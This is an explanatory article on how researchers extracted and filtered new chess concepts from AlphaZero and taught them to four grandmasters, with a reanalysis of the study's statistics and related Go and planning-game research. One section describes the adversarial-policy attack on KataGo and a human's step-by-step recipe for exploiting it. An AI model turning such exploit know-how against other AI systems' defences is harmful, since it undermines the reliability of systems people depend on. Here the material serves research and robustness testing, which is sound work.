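
### Teaching a weaker network

The teachability filter uses an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each vector, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's games for prototypes, meaning positions where the chosen line scores higher on the concept than a rejected line at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into a teaching set and a test set.

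The student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the finished one in fewer than 20 percent of the test positions. The researchers trained it on the teaching set until its move probabilities came closer to the finished network's, then measured how often the two agreed on the unseen prototypes. If the vector stands for something reusable, practice on some of its prototypes should help with the others.

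A weak network would probably improve with any lessons from a strong one, so Schut and colleagues also taught a student network with random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled with AlphaZero's moves. This control is important because even a meaningless vector can have many prototypes by chance. If it had an even chance of passing each step, it would pass all five about once in 32 tries, giving it more than 900 prototypes among the 30,000 positions searched. In the preprint, they describe selecting the comparison positions with a randomly generated vector, which is the right way to account for these chance matches.

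In the plotted examples, students taught with a concept's prototypes learned to solve new prototypes of it much faster than students taught with random positions. Fifty rounds of practice on a small set brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The concept-taught students also did better on random positions, though by less, so another possible explanation is that the prototypes were simply more instructive positions.

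Another check in the preprint counts against this explanation. Schut and colleagues estimated which concepts were related by whether they appeared in the same positions. After studying one concept, a student improved more on related concepts than on unrelated ones, even after they accounted for some concepts being easier to learn. So the lessons did teach something specific to the concept.

However, the students were very weak. Those whose results were plotted came from 16,000 steps into training. In McGrath and colleagues' training run, AlphaZero at 16,000 steps lost all 100 games against the version from 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of that study, judged that the earlier version had only a crude grasp of piece values. Such a student lacks far more than one advanced concept, so teaching it shows that a vector's prototypes have something learnable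 in common, but not that a strong player would find that common element new or useful.

This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report that figure for the rule used to choose a student, which has a 20 percent limit, so it is unclear how many candidates failed because the student learned nothing from them.

### Scoring novelty

For the candidates that remained, Schut and colleagues compared how well directions from human games and directions from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the vector. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that replaces a table of activations with a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. Call the directions from human games h₁, h₂ and so on, and those from AlphaZero's games a₁, a₂ and so on. The novelty score is

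min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

The first term is the squared error that remains after combining *k* human directions, with the best possible weights β, to get as close to *v* as possible. The other term is the same for AlphaZero's directions, with weights γ. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reproduce the vector better. (The published formula uses the decomposition's other set of directions, which have one entry per position and so are the wrong length to combine into *v*.)

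For the vector (0, 1) from the earlier example, with *k* = 1, suppose the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0.6, 0.8). The closest multiple of (1, 0) to (0, 1) is the zero vector, so the human error is 1. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction is (0.48, 0.64), which leaves an error of 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. The score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the vector counts as novel.

Using every available direction would favour AlphaZero's games, because they have a higher rank. Schut and colleagues therefore tried many values of *k* and kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions did better at every value. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

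Nearly all the rejected candidates fail the teachability test. If 10,000 candidates entered it, 240 would pass, and about 175 of those would also pass the novelty test. Almost three-quarters of the vectors that reach the novelty test pass it, perhaps because Schut and colleagues had already restricted the search to AlphaZero's own games and late-learned moves.

### Vectors without descriptions

This process produces a list of numbers and a set of positions. In one prototype, most players would continue White's attack on Black's exposed king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its own first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvring across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. "Use the whole board" is old advice, and a player given only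 the label would not know when to follow it.

To interpret the vectors, the researchers linked the new concepts to known ones. For each concept, they estimated how well the presence of the others predicted its presence, and drew a link where the relationship was statistically significant. One new concept had strong links to "recapture" and to "space", the amount of the board that a player controls. This fits the concept's positions, but the full map contains 791 concepts and 29 percent of all possible links, so the average concept links to about 228 others. Knowing that a new concept is related to space therefore does not narrow down its meaning much, and a learner still needs the examples.

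### What the method takes for granted

The known concepts that Schut and colleagues recovered support the assumption that concepts are directions in the activations. The new vectors support it less than they may seem to, because the optimisation would return a vector even if AlphaZero represented its plan in some other way.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the comparison of good and inferior lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart trained a second network to represent each activation as a combination of a few features, and to separate the features that the two lines shared from those that distinguished them. Some features seemed to track recognisable ideas, such as the safety of a piece or a threat from a rook, although Poupart picked these examples by hand. A weighted sum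 of the features barely distinguished positions in good lines from those in inferior ones, scoring 0.58 on a measure where guessing gives roughly 0.5.

This suggests that the difference between a good plan and a worse one is often hard to detect in the activations, at least with this method. It doesn't refute Schut and colleagues, who look for a separate vector for each plan and don't need one direction that separates good lines from bad ones everywhere.

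Schut and colleagues also look for a single concept behind each plan, though they acknowledge that a plan may involve several. Suppose a plan both gains space and shelters the king, and the rejected lines do neither. The smallest vector will mainly represent whichever idea shows up more strongly in the activations, or it will mix the two. A player who studied the prototypes might then learn only one of the ideas, or struggle to see what the prototypes had in common.

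The novelty score falls furthest short of measuring what it is supposed to show. It uses AlphaZero's encoding of human games as a stand-in for human knowledge (H), but those games leave out some of what players know. A grandmaster can know an idea and rarely play it. Schut and colleagues note that people often choose safer or simpler moves because they have limited time and energy, or set problems in the hope that a human opponent will go wrong. The score may also favour AlphaZero, because the candidate vectors came from its games. A fairer check on novelty is to give the positions to strong players before any teaching. The four grandmasters in the study found AlphaZero's move in 13 of the 52 puzzles they tried at that stage.

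Some of the concepts the method finds could also be specific to one network. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which Black has two well-regarded replies. Two of the networks gave about 90 percent of their probability to one reply, and the other two gave more than 85 percent to the other, though chess players consider the replies about equally good. Outside researchers can't easily check whether the concepts also differ between networks, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games.

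### Human concepts in the deeper layers

Schut and colleagues concentrated on late layers partly because these tend to hold more complex concepts and are closer to the choice of move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in a transformer, a different type of network that is used in most language models. Their transformer has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level by predicting moves, without search.

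They tested for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares deep in enemy territory). One of their three methods adapted the vector search of Schut and colleagues, penalising violated inequalities instead of forbidding them. In the early layers, their probes detected concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had dropped to between 50 and 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

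Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts. The paper describes the loss as 10 to 20 percent, but the drops in its main results range from 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and method. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers become increasingly alien.

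The fading is consistent with McGrath and colleagues' finding that human concepts explain AlphaZero's later layers poorly. It is a reason to look for new concepts in those layers, but it doesn't show that new concepts have replaced the old ones. Near its output, a network may discard information it has finished using. For example, a probe could detect Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces in AlphaZero's early layers but not in its last one, and that measure had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluations.

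Lomasov and colleagues' results are also in some tension with those for AlphaZero. They took their ordinary-chess examples from the same puzzle set that Schut and colleagues used, and in AlphaZero the vectors for that set still met about 90 percent of the conditions in the late layers. The two tests differ, since Schut and colleagues compared chosen lines with rejected ones and Lomasov and colleagues compared positions with and without a concept. Even so, human concepts may fade less in some strong chess networks than in others.

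Probes don't show how a network uses the information they detect. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) comes closer to showing this for another chess network by measuring how much the moves each layer favours would raise or lower the values of Stockfish's concepts. But like the probes, it starts from a list of concepts that people wrote.

### Concepts written as rules

Newer work doesn't use the activations. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, ask a language model to propose a chess idea, or motif, as a short computer program that returns true or false for any position. They test it on 100,000 positions that the current version of Stockfish rates as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as clearly worse. "Ahead in material", for example, is true in 61.5 percent of the better positions and 5.5 percent of the worse ones.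 They keep a motif if the percentage is more than one point higher for the better positions and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a stronger one. They give the language model the results and have it try again, for 100 rounds in all.

To explain why one move is better than another, researchers look for motifs that are true in positions that follow the better move and false in positions that follow the worse one. They also test each motif on positions where the player makes the better move but later loses the advantage. Many plausible explanations fail this second test. One motif, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated the original examples perfectly but was still true after the advantage was gone.

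A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups of positions. When Press and Golubev simply asked Anthropic's model Fable 5 for explanations, the average score was 3.1 percent. When the model used the motifs it had found through repeated testing, the average rose to 29.6 percent, the highest of the eight models they tried. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the tested motifs in 60 percent of 232 comparisons, but the margin of error, 49 to 71 percent, includes 50 percent, so the preference may be due to chance.

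These motifs have names and exact definitions, unlike the vectors from AlphaZero, but Press and Golubev don't claim that Stockfish uses them. The method is also limited to motifs that a language model proposes, which are mostly standard chess knowledge such as the bishop pair or a dangerous passed pawn.

A few motifs are stranger. One counts only the pieces inside a block of squares in the middle of the board. Another is true when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Chess players have no word for that condition, but it can be stated in one sentence, whereas Schut and colleagues could explain the vectors from AlphaZero to the grandmasters only through examples.

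## What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The filtering left Schut and colleagues with unnamed vectors that nobody could describe well. To test whether people could learn what the vectors stood for, the researchers gave chess positions to four of the world's strongest players and measured whether the players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

Schut and colleagues thank the four players by name in their preprint. Vladimir Kramnik of Russia was world champion from 2000 to 2007. Dommaraju Gukesh of India won the same title in December 2024, after the experiment. Hou Yifan of China is a four-time women's world champion, and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave of France won the 2021 world title in blitz, a very fast form of chess. Kramnik had already co-authored the AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the four knew the program's play well beforehand. The published scores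 are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which are his.

### Puzzles, a lesson and new puzzles

Each grandmaster began with four puzzles for each of their new concepts. Each puzzle was a prototype of its concept, and the right answer was the move AlphaZero had chosen. Three of the players had three concepts each, or 12 puzzles in total, and the fourth had four concepts, or 16 puzzles.

For the lesson, the players looked at the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuation and some of the other lines from its search, but no commentary. Schut and colleagues chose this as the simplest way to teach, because it avoids the risk that a written explanation is wrong. It also resembles how chess players normally train, by solving puzzles on a theme.

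Finally, the players solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided each concept's puzzles between the opening and closing sets, so neither set should have been harder on average. The researchers' count of 36 to 48 puzzles per player includes the opening set twice, so each player saw only 24 or 31 different positions.

The grandmasters worked at home, with about two hours for the first set, one for the lesson and two for the final set, which allowed 15 or 20 minutes of teaching per concept. They also wrote down their reasoning, and a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it also makes the scores depend partly on how someone interpreted the players' notes.

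The players never received names for the concepts, so they had to work out from a few examples what the positions had in common. The researchers wanted to try as many concepts as they could, so they gave each grandmaster different ones. Each of the 13 concepts was studied by only one player, which limits what anyone can conclude about a particular concept.

### The scores

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
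|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, a rise from 25 to 47 percent. (The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percent, apparently because it ignores that the closing set was one puzzle shorter.)

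Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary if someone repeated the experiment with other concepts. The reported gain is about seven standard errors above zero, which would almost rule out luck.

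But the published counts rule out a standard error that small. The gain for each concept is a whole number, and the 13 gains add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative. The least scattered gains that fit are five of 2, three of 1, three of 0 and two of -1. Their sample standard deviation is 1.14, and dividing that by the square root of 13 gives 0.32, the smallest possible standard error.

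This is the minimum, since any other set of gains that fits the counts is more scattered. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. If the lessons did nothing, the usual test gives at least about a 2 percent probability of a result this far from zero. A cruder test, which counts only the eight rises and two falls, gives 11 percent. Schut and colleagues may have defined the standard error differently, but the main text of their article doesn't explain the figure, and the preprint's account of the human study doesn't include one.

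The improvement is probably real, but much less certain than the published figure suggests. Nearly half of it comes from Grandmaster 1, who solved five of 24 puzzles, all after the lesson. If the lesson had made no difference, the random division of puzzles would have put all five in the set given after the lesson about 2 percent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for one player, although it is the most striking of four results. The other three grandmasters together solved 13 of 40 puzzles before the lesson and 19 of 39 after it, a gain that chance could easily produce.

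The results for single concepts are too noisy to support firm conclusions. If a grandmaster had a 36 percent chance of solving any puzzle, the overall rate in the study, and lessons had no effect, comparing four puzzles before with four after would still show a rise for a little over a third of concepts and a fall for about as many. Among 13 concepts, chance alone would produce four or five rises, and the study found eight. Schut and colleagues conclude that humans could learn the majority of the concepts, but the data support only the weaker claim that the players learned something.

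The same caution applies to the concepts that, in Kim's account, none of the grandmasters learned, because only one grandmaster tried each of them, for 20 minutes at most.

### A bishop move that weakens the king

For one of the new concepts, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it. Schut and colleagues offer this as evidence that people can learn the concept, but it is weak evidence. If the player would have solved two of the eight puzzles without the lesson, the random division of the puzzles would have put both in the set after the lesson about one time in five. The puzzles do show well what the players had to learn.

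Chess players write a move as the move number, a letter for the piece and the square where it lands. Columns are lettered a to h, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side, so 9.Bg5 means White's ninth move puts a bishop on g5.

In one of the opening puzzles, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to play, except that the pawn is on h6. White has in effect given Black a free move, but it harms Black, whose king will soon castle behind that pawn.

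The harm becomes clear three moves later. After some exchanges in the centre, White's queen stands on d4, and Black moves a knight to g4 so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. AlphaZero captures the knight when White might be expected to save the queen. It lets Black take the queen, then takes the bishop that captured it.

By the standard count, White has made a bad trade, giving up a queen worth nine points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn worth seven together. Players do sacrifice queens, but usually for something immediate such as checkmate. Here White gets no quick return and keeps bringing out pieces while Black's king remains exposed. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better with the pawn on h6 and would be losing without it.

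Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the study, compares the two versions of the position and reaches the same conclusion. It also gives a more practical reason for 9.Bg5. After the natural 9.Be3, Black can trade knights, move the other knight aside and push a pawn to f5 with a good game. That push is less effective with the pawn already on h6, so 9.Bg5 helps even if the queen sacrifice never happens.

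In another puzzle from the same concept, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move. Five moves later it gives away the b-file pawn in front of its own king, letting Black's queen capture it with check. Losing the pawn opens lines for White's pieces, and White comes out better after several more sacrifices. The grandmaster missed this move too. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster wrote that the queen move was "useful" because it stopped a knight from coming to e4 and protected f4, and that the pawn advance "is not natural".

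In both puzzles, White makes a modest move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice for long-term gain. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical ideas against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but they concede that the exact link between the examples is unclear. The description is accurate, but it also fits a great deal of good chess, and a player who had read only that would probably still play 9.Be3.

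This is also the concept that the researchers linked to space and recapture in their graph of known and new concepts. When the new concept is present, White's space tends to increase, but when White already has a lot of space, the new concept is less likely to appear. Schut and colleagues think this is because the plan aims to gain space, which is easier for a side that has little. The links with recapture are positive in both directions, which suggests that the plan may involve winning material back later, as White partly does after giving up the queen. These interpretations are reasonable, but the researchers were looking at the puzzles when they made them.

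In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also show two puzzles for a concept that one grandmaster didn't learn. The player found AlphaZero's move in one, 33.g4, and missed it in the other, 18.a4. Both are pawn moves, but on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of a game. Perhaps the player never saw the common idea, or found 33.g4 for ordinary reasons without needing the concept. Solving a puzzle shows that someone found the move and could justify it, but not necessarily that they used the concept behind it.

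### Missing knowledge or missed calculation

The Lichess blog post questions whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts. It argues that strong players often notice a familiar idea in a position but reject the move because they overlook a critical reply later in the line, or because they find it hard to weigh one good idea against another. Provoking a pawn move to weaken a king is an old plan that any grandmaster knows. The player probably missed that the queen sacrifice works, which AlphaZero could see because its search examines so many lines.

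Schut and colleagues distinguish between abilities that come from sheer computing power, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and from knowledge people don't have. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge, or M−H. If the grandmasters missed 9.Bg5 only because they couldn't calculate far enough, the puzzle doesn't belong in M−H.

The objection is persuasive for this puzzle but less so for the study as a whole. Weaker calculation can explain why the players missed moves in the first set of puzzles, but not why they did better in the last set, because players don't become better calculators in an hour. Unless the gain was luck, something in the lesson must have helped. The players may have learned a concept, or only a better sense of which odd-looking moves deserve a longer look.

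Schut and colleagues come close to a middle position. They suspect that people and AlphaZero share many of the same ideas but differ over when to apply them. Human players learn early that the queen is valuable and that the pawns in front of the king should stay put, so they rarely consider a plan that breaks both rules. Nobody taught AlphaZero such rules. It puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. On this view, the grandmasters learned when to apply a familiar idea, which is useful even if they learned no new ideas.

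### What else could explain the gain

Any puzzles from a very strong player might help, whatever concept they illustrate. Schut and colleagues controlled for this with the machine student by comparing it with another that studied random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

A control group would have been hard to arrange because so few people play at this level. But since each player studied different concepts, the researchers could easily have added some puzzles from the other players' concepts to each closing set. If the grandmasters had improved as much on concepts they hadn't studied, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's play. If they had improved only on the concepts they studied, the case for those concepts would be much stronger.

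Researchers have run better-controlled chess lessons with easier material. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that taught forks and pins (a pinned piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it). Some learners saw recommended moves with no explanation, some got placebic explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information, and others got explanations they could act on. Everyone then took a test, so researchers could compare the groups to tell whether learners benefit from the content of an explanation or only from practice and attention. The tactics were basic and every puzzle had a single two-move solution, which made the experiment much simpler to run than one at the limit of what grandmasters know.

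Schut and colleagues acknowledge that after an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, the players may have realised that the answer was usually a strange move and started looking for strange moves. They argue that top players routinely search for non-obvious ideas, so they are harder to prime in this way than weaker players.

The reply is only partly convincing. These players do look for hidden ideas, but they still chose natural moves in most of the opening puzzles, and one of them solved none. They also had no way to know at first how unconventional the answers would be. A grandmaster who learned only to distrust the first move that came to mind could score higher on every concept, and the study could not distinguish this from learning the concepts.

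The researchers mention other influences, including differences in puzzle difficulty and overthinking. Someone who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may reject a simple move that is correct. In that case the scores would understate what the players had learned.

A grandmaster's answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A different move counted as wrong even if it was nearly as good, or would work better against a tired human opponent. So a higher score shows that a player thinks more like AlphaZero in these positions, but is only indirect evidence that the player would win more games.

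Nobody tested the players again weeks later or checked whether they used the ideas in their own games. All the positions came from standard chess, as Lomasov and colleagues point out, so it is unknown whether the concepts would help in Chess960.

The grandmasters' comments were favourable. They called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and described one as "something new". One player found a position "very complicated", and another idea was "hard to spot" even after the solution was shown. Coming from such experienced players, these comments are good evidence that the moves were surprising, but they are little evidence of whether the players could use the ideas afterwards.

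Schut and colleagues are careful about most of this. They call the study a proof of concept and say that only a larger one could support statistical conclusions, which seems inconsistent with their claim of statistical significance. Neel Nanda, who runs a different interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described the result more boldly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, where he chose it as one of his two favourite successes of the field. He said that AlphaZero could solve the problems and the grandmasters couldn't, and that the grandmasters then learned the concept. But the grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, and the evidence that they learned any given concept is weak.

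But Nanda also said "I don't want to overhype this". He knew of no other case of people learning superhuman knowledge from an AI system, and he thought chess was easier than other fields in many ways. His main point was that the attempt could have failed completely and didn't. That seems fair, since all four experts moved towards AlphaZero's choices after an hour of study without a teacher who could answer questions.

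### Lessons without words

Besides the risk of oversimplifying, Schut and colleagues see another difficulty with naming the concepts. They argue that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one, because words already have meanings, so a truly new concept might need a new term.

If the gain is real, it is some evidence against the idea that people need new words to learn from machines, since the players learned from examples instead. But the researchers never compared lessons with and without a name for the concept, so the study can't show whether a name would have sped up the lessons, made no difference, or misled the players by suggesting something too familiar.

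The study also did not test the abilities that a word for a concept helps with most. No grandmaster had to explain a concept to another, and they could not have compared their understanding because no two studied the same one. To pass on what AlphaZero had taught them, they would have had to share the puzzles. Nobody asked them to sort new positions by whether they showed the concept. A player can find the right move in a position without being able to explain the concept or sort positions this way.

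The players described the positions in the vocabulary they already had. They wrote of protecting squares and of pawn breaks (pawn advances that open up a position), and called an idea "not natural" where it departed from normal practice. This works well for a single position, because chess has a rich language for individual moves. It is harder to describe whatever the bishop move and the queen move have in common. The researchers' description of it is too broad to guide a player, and the variations are too specific to apply to other positions. A useful name would have to pick out something in between, and nobody has yet shown that the players had a clear enough idea of it to name.

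Schut and colleagues suggest giving future players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero. A grandmaster who preferred 9.Be3 could then play it out and find out what was wrong with it. The blog post on Lichess shows that part of the answer can be put in ordinary chess terms, since Black gets to push a pawn to f5 in good conditions. We don't know how many of the 13 concepts could be fully explained this way, because the players never had the chance to ask.

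## Other evidence that people can learn what machines discover

Other research covers some of the gaps in the grandmaster study, such as the missing control group, though usually with simpler ideas than AlphaZero's.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The largest body of evidence comes from Go records. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they compared the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after the move KataGo chose. If KataGo's move would win 52 percent of the time and the professional's 49 percent, the professional lost three points and scored 97 out of 100. The researchers graded only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work suggested that most learning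 from AI happens.

Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other strong programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. These novel moves began to come earlier in the game. Before the strong programs appeared, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, so the gap shrank to 0.09.

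Players could have achieved much of this by memorising the programs' moves, so the researchers tested that explanation. About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed those moves. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 percent of games are unique by move 21 and nobody can memorise an answer to every new position. Players' replies also improved just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database and dated them just before the strong programs arrived, so that a sequence copied from a program would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

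These tests make it unlikely that professionals were only reciting whole sequences, but they are weaker at ruling out copying on a smaller scale. They would count a move taken from another program, or from KataGo's second choice, as the player's own. A player can also carry one local pattern, such as the early 3-3 invasion, into an otherwise new game without knowing why it works. Because professionals train with programs like KataGo, a player who absorbed KataGo's preferences would score better even where those preferences are wrong. There was also no comparison group, since every professional could use the programs. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play.

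Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured strategic tension, which is how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. When it is high, a single stone can affect several fights at once. In professional games, strategic tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. They link the early rise to the first programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. But no program could beat a top professional until 2016, so players probably had other reasons to change their style before then.

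The same analysis suggests that professionals picked up more than surface habits from programs. Programs in computer tournaments play further from the previous move and nearer the edge than people do. Since 2016, professionals have shifted slightly the other way, playing closer to the previous move and further from the edge. But they also leave more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did, as strong programs do.

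Go professionals learned mostly by example, but with KataGo they could also try a different move and see at once how the program's estimate changed. The grandmasters in the chess study could not do this.

### A way to beat KataGo

The best example of one person learning a machine's discovery also comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass and trained the adversary again, and it found a different weakness.

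In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

The adversary won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 passes of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. With 10 million passes per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Yet the adversary is bad at Go, and Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice.

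Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the study, examined the adversary's game records. FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the project, published Pelrine's analysis of how the trap works in *Adversarial policies in Go*. Pelrine then used the method without computer help. FAR AI's *Human games* lists 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. In the remaining game Pelrine captured the ring but lost on points. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

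The 14 wins were against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that other people built, though Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported them as wins over KataGo. Pelrine also beat KataGo itself when it used 100,000 passes per move.

Pelrine did more than imitate the adversary, because his version of the attack worked better than the adversary's against another program, Leela Zero. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won six of nine. The comparison isn't exact, since Leela Zero could search up to 40,000 positions per move against the adversary and only 4,096 in Pelrine's nine games, but Pelrine also beat it once at 100,000. Players outside the project have since used the attack on several other programs.

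The idea was easy to pass on because it uses only things that Go players already know. Pelrine's recipe is to build an inner group, lure the program into surrounding it, then surround that ring and make its capture certain before the program reacts, while holding enough of the rest of the board to win. People hadn't known that strong programs fail to respond to this threat in time. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The case shows that people can learn something that a machine found and they had missed. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn an unfamiliar concept from a machine.

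### Teaching by feedback and by written rule

Experiments with ordinary volunteers can have proper control groups. Callaway, Jain and colleagues taught people a strategy that a computer had worked out for a small planning game (*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, 2022). The player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. Each stop has a reward or a loss, hidden until the player pays one dollar of play money to see it. The amounts are at most 4 on the first step, at most 8 on the second, and either 24 or 48 on the last.

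The computed strategy is to look at the end points first and, on finding a 48, to stop looking and go there. Even with the worst possible earlier stops, that path is worth 48 − 8 − 4 = 36. A path that ends in 24 is worth at most 24 + 8 + 4 = 36, so only another path ending in 48 could be worth more.

A tutoring program checked every click. When someone looked in the wrong place, it showed where they should have looked and made them wait before continuing. The researchers then tested everyone without the tutor, on a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 100 is the best possible play. In an experiment with 151 people, the tutored group scored 94.4, compared with 77.0 for people who had practised alone and 73.5 for people whose feedback concerned only the spider's moves. The benefit carried over to a longer, five-step game 24 hours later, in which tutored people scored 81.2 and those who had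 practised alone scored 57.6.

However, people could find this strategy without a machine. Those who practised alone started from the end in 66 percent of test rounds, so the tutor mainly made the strategy more common. Callaway and colleagues also built a game in which the rewards had no such pattern and the best strategy was more complicated, which is closer to teaching something from M−H. Tutored people still scored better than the others, but they used a strategy close to the computed one only 16.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for people who had practised alone.

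People also failed to learn when the strategy applied. In a follow-up experiment, they kept using it in a game where it had no particular advantage. A concept should help people tell which cases it fits, but these learners had picked up only a procedure. When the task changed to finding cheap hotels on a road trip, a problem with the same structure, tutored people looked first at the end of the route in only 46 percent of rounds.

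Another of the experiments, with 417 people, tested the tutor's two kinds of feedback separately and together. People who got no feedback scored 75.8. Those who were only shown the right step scored slightly lower, at 71.8, and those who only got waiting penalties scored 77.7. Only people who got both did clearly better, scoring 87.5. This suggests that showing learners the right answer may not be enough to teach them, although a grandmaster studying AlphaZero's moves is much more motivated than a volunteer in an online game.

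Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found a related pattern in 74 studies of people working with AI systems. Only ten of the studies told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. When people saw explanations of the AI's output but didn't get this feedback, the human and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

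Written rules can also teach people a strategy. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, gave 42 people a strategy that a computer had found for a similar game. Half got a flowchart for checking whether a click was allowed. The other half got two sentences saying what to click first, when to stop, and what to click next. The group with the two sentences was faster and followed the strategy in 85.2 percent of their clicks, compared with 68.8 percent for the flowchart group. In an earlier experiment, people without an aid matched the strategy in 31 percent of clicks.

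But the researchers had disguised the task as entering a pass-code to land on another planet, and never told participants that the numbers were rewards. The participants carried out a good planning strategy without knowing that they were planning. Anyone who looked only at their clicks would have concluded that they had learned the strategy.

### A strategy passed between strangers

For a machine's idea to become part of human knowledge, people have to be able to teach it to one another after the machine has gone. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,155 people. Each made ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and 400 points. A player could earn 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points by accepting three losses of 50 to reach the part of the network where every link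 was worth 400. The more obvious approach, taking the best link on offer at each move, earned at most 10 × 200 = 2,000.

A small neural network found this strategy after about five minutes of training. None of the 195 people in the first generation found it.

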